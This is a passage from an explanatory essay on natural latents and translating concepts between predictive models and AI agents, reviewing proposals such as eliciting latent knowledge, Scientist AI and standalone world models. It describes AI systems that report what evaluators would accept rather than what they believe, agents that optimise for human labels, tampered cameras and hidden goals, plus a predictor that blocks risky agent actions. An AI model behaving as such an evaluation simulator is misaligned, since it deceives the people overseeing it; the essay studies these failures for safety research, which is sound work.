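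Engineers should measure every term on the same recorded days to avoid the problem of two systems that only nearly agree. They can also define the label as the output of the encoder that uses X₁. This makes one redundancy term zero, which lowers the bound to 0.07 bits and the error rate to 3.5%.

The mediation error is the hardest term to measure. It is the difference in log loss between a forecaster that sees only M and one that also sees X₁. If the second forecaster is poorly trained, the difference comes out too small and the guarantee looks stronger than it is. The measurement also needs a lot of data. If the difference varies by about one bit from day to day, estimating its average to within about 0.01 bits takes 10,000 days, or 27 years in a single building. The engineers would therefore need a good simulator or a lot of buildings.

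### What the guarantee leaves out

The budget applies to the best possible decoder, which engineers may not be able to find. Suppose M contains 40 random bits, and the window is open exactly when an odd number of the first 20 are on. M determines whether the window is open, but a linear probe would do hardly better than guessing. The budget is still useful because the mediation test doesn't use the decoder. If the best decoder should make at most 3.5% errors under the budget and the engineers' decoder makes 20%, they know to look for a better decoder instead of concluding that the agent lacks the concept.

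The construction also starts from the predictor's latents, so it can miss concepts that only the agent has. But *Why Care About Natural Latents?* notes that the theorem also works in the other direction, so a mediating latent in the predictor approximately determines any variable in the agent that can be learned from either hour alone. A concept that only the agent has must then depend on something that can't be learned from at least one of the two hours, such as an input the predictor never receives or the agent's own plans. A reader of the essay pointed out that AI systems can learn from variables that people can't learn much from. The reply was that the theorem allows this, since the two models have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. That is true, but the guarantee doesn't cover the extra variables.

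The budget also doesn't show that the agent *uses* a concept when it chooses what to do. Only the intervention in the last step can provide evidence of that. Flipping the window variable shouldn't change how the network responds to a broken radiator.

The most serious gap concerns things that sensors don't determine. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's paper noted that people often care about such things. Suppose the engineers want to know whether the tenants feel comfortable, and each hour of readings leaves half a bit of uncertainty about it. The bound is then 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.05 bits, but a yes-or-no question has at most 1 bit of entropy. Better sensors might help with comfort, but it is less clear what sensor would help determine whether the tenants were treated fairly.

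### Proposals that rely on a predictor

Several researchers have proposed using predictive models to make AI systems safer, and each proposal needs some version of the same translation between concepts.

| Proposal | What the predictor is for | Where the concept has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment by default | Further training turns it into the agent | In the predictor |
| Retargeting the search | It could help engineers recognise concepts in the agent | In the agent |
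| Eliciting latent knowledge | It forecasts what cameras will show, so that a planner can choose actions | In the predictor, with a second model to translate it |
| Scientist AI | It estimates whether statements are true and blocks risky actions | In the predictor, under a name in ordinary language |
| Standalone world models | It is the final product, which people read for themselves | In the predictor, in a form people can follow |

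Wentworth argued in *Alignment by Default* (2020) that a system trained only to predict large amounts of data might learn human values as one of its natural abstractions. A little further training on imperfect examples of good behaviour might then be enough to make the system pursue those values, because it would already have a concept of them that the training could select.

The main objection is that concepts other than human values also fit the examples. People have to label the examples, and a system that predicts people well could also represent how they assign labels, including their mistakes. That concept fits the training data at least as well as human values do. An agent that adopted it would try to produce whatever people would label as good.

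Wentworth later suggested retargeting the search, which doesn't need labels. Some capable agents may contain a general-purpose search process that takes a goal as an input. Engineers could find where the agent stores the goal and overwrite it with another of the agent's own concepts. A reference model would help them find the right concept, but the method also requires the agent's search process to be separate from its goal. The evidence that agents have such a process is thin. Researchers changed what the Sokoban agent did by editing its plan for particular boxes, but they did not give it a new goal.

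### Wentworth's warning about language models

In discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth warned against applying any of the theory directly to language models, although they are the most capable predictors available and many agents are built on them. He wrote that anyone trying to do this is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. He plans to work out the core of a theory of agency first and then find a way to put it into practice, possibly with help from AI.

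He didn't spell out his reasons there, but *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to his and Lorell's work, offers one. Latents are specific to an environment, and a language model's environment is mostly text that people wrote. A natural latent between two halves of a document might be its author, topic or style. A document about strawberries reflects the fruit only through what somebody chose to write about it.

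The warning seems right about using a language model as a ready-made reference for concepts such as trees. It is a little surprising, because *Why Care About Natural Latents?* mentions language models as systems whose predictions about text roughly match people's. But the essay also says that everyday concepts such as "car" and "tree" probably require structures made of several natural latents, which the theory doesn't yet describe. The warning applies less to the heating example, where both networks read the same thermometers and the concept is much simpler.

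### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a predictor that has information its users can't see. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. The predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them. Some videos look good only because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast these videos correctly, the predictor must in some sense account for the swap or the tampering.

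The proposed remedy is a **reporter**, a second model that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The researchers train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's latents into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault.
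- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

Both get every training question right if the people who supplied the answers made no mistakes. If they did make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies those mistakes.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to functions like the direct translator. If the human concept is natural over the video and the predictor's latents mediate, some translation exists. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will choose that translation over the human simulator. It also doesn't cover the most important cases, where a perfect swap leaves the video looking the same as it would with the real diamond in place, so the video doesn't determine where the diamond is. If perfect swaps are rare, the average redundancy error can still be tiny, but a tiny average doesn't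 guarantee an accurate translation in those cases, just as it doesn't for the burst pipe.

The reference model for the heating network has the same weakness. Its labels come from thermometer readings, so a decoder may learn to report what the readings imply about the window rather than what the agent's state implies about it. The two differ if somebody tapes a hand warmer to a thermometer and the agent has another way to notice the tampering.

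Rewarding reporters for particular kinds of answer hasn't solved the problem so far. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's state changes. A human simulator can also get that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations a person would consider possible.

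Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. In one of their examples, an AI system reads reports of temperature, rain and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't check the answer directly and can only reward whatever answer they think is most likely. An honest system reports the answer it believes is most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" reports the answer the evaluator would accept.

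They prove two results about systems that perform perfectly in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every such system is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless something in the training favours one well-performing system over another. Feedback that depends only on behaviour can't do this with certainty.

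The proofs assume that the developers and the system use the same variables, so they leave out the question of translation, which natural latents address. The two lines of work therefore cover different parts of the problem, since a solution would have to show that a translation exists and also get training to find it. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but they suggest feedback based on a system's internal state as one direction for experiments, and a reference model could supply some of that feedback. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard, and the new proofs help with the latter.

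### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is designed to have named latents from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose variables are statements in ordinary language. Given some context and a statement, it estimates the probability that the statement is true. LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded to build the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI* where the predictor estimates a 0.05 probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

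The training data include verified measurements as facts and most other text as "somebody wrote X", with the source and date. When the system explains why somebody wrote X, it must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation. This is supposed to give it practice at judging whether X is true, even when nobody has checked. Users can then ask whether X is true instead of what a person would say.

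The predictor could also act as a check on an agent without anyone having to interpret the agent's internal workings. Before the agent acts, the predictor would estimate how much the action raises the risk of some specified harm, and ordinary program code would block the action if the increase was too large. The agent wouldn't need to share any of the predictor's concepts, but the predictor would still need a concept of the harm, and people would have to decide which harms count.

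Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals, because it never rewards a forecast for its effects on the world. Their main theorem states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, if the networks' starting weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

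The argument that R is tiny assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk about the project, illustrates this with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a game lasts 100 moves, a random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding all the good moves. But a network's errors aren't independent like the random player's moves. Many of its forecasts may depend on one internal variable, so a single flaw there could bias them all in the same direction. The theorem allows for any correlations because R and C can be any size, but that makes their actual sizes crucial.

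Named latents don't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge either. Bengio says the system's answers may leave out things it has learned, but that with enough data and computing power people could trust the answers it gives with high confidence. People can turn an uncertain forecast into a question that the system could answer with high confidence, such as whether the probability of harm is between 90% and 95%. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he mentioned that a latent's meaning could drift from the words that name it. If a latent named "the window is open" came to mean "people would say the window is open", its name would hide the change. According to the 2026 paper, the network might also have beliefs that it can't express as statements.

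Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Ward is an author of both papers. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects more broadly that even a successful version would have the same kinds of alignment failure as an agent.

Scientist AI is still a design, supported by a mathematical argument. The paper lists what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't give an algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. A working version would make the fourth step of the construction much easier for someone reading an agent's concepts, because the latents would come with names. Engineers would still have to check the names against a few windows.

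### Standalone world models

Thane Ruthenis doubts that researchers will work out how to align general AI agents in time, so he wants to build a powerful world model with no agent attached instead. In his agenda, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025), he aims for a model that people could read like a very large, well-organised computer program.

The plan relies on compression. As with the Solomonoff inductors, the shortest description of a large body of data should store each shared fact only once. In this model, the higher-level variables should hold those facts. To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure length in a language people already understand, such as Python. Any new vocabulary in the model would have to be defined in that language, and he expects the shortest definitions to consist of steps people could follow one at a time.

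He divides the work into three problems. One is to learn the higher-level variables from low-level data, where he builds on Wentworth and Lorell. Another is to recognise a familiar object when it appears in an unfamiliar form. The last is to sort raw data into comparable examples. This is the problem of dividing up the world, which users of the translation theorem must solve themselves.

The main objection is that short programs aren't always readable. A commenter on the agenda pointed out that some Python programs are hard to understand because they are so short, and doubted that any language makes everything written in it clear. Ruthenis hopes the real world has enough simple structure to avoid such programs. Another commenter argued that people can't read most of their own world models either, and guessed, with great uncertainty, that insisting on readability would make a system about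 as useful as an ordinary one from four generations earlier. Safety is also a problem, because the process that builds such a model would itself have to be a powerful optimiser.

In an update on Manifund, a website for funding research projects, Ruthenis lists five steps from a mathematical definition of a well-structured world model to working code. He hasn't finished the first. He gives himself a 50% chance of completing the theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. He thinks the fourth step, making the algorithm fast enough to run, is the riskiest. It might require a discovery as big as deep learning.
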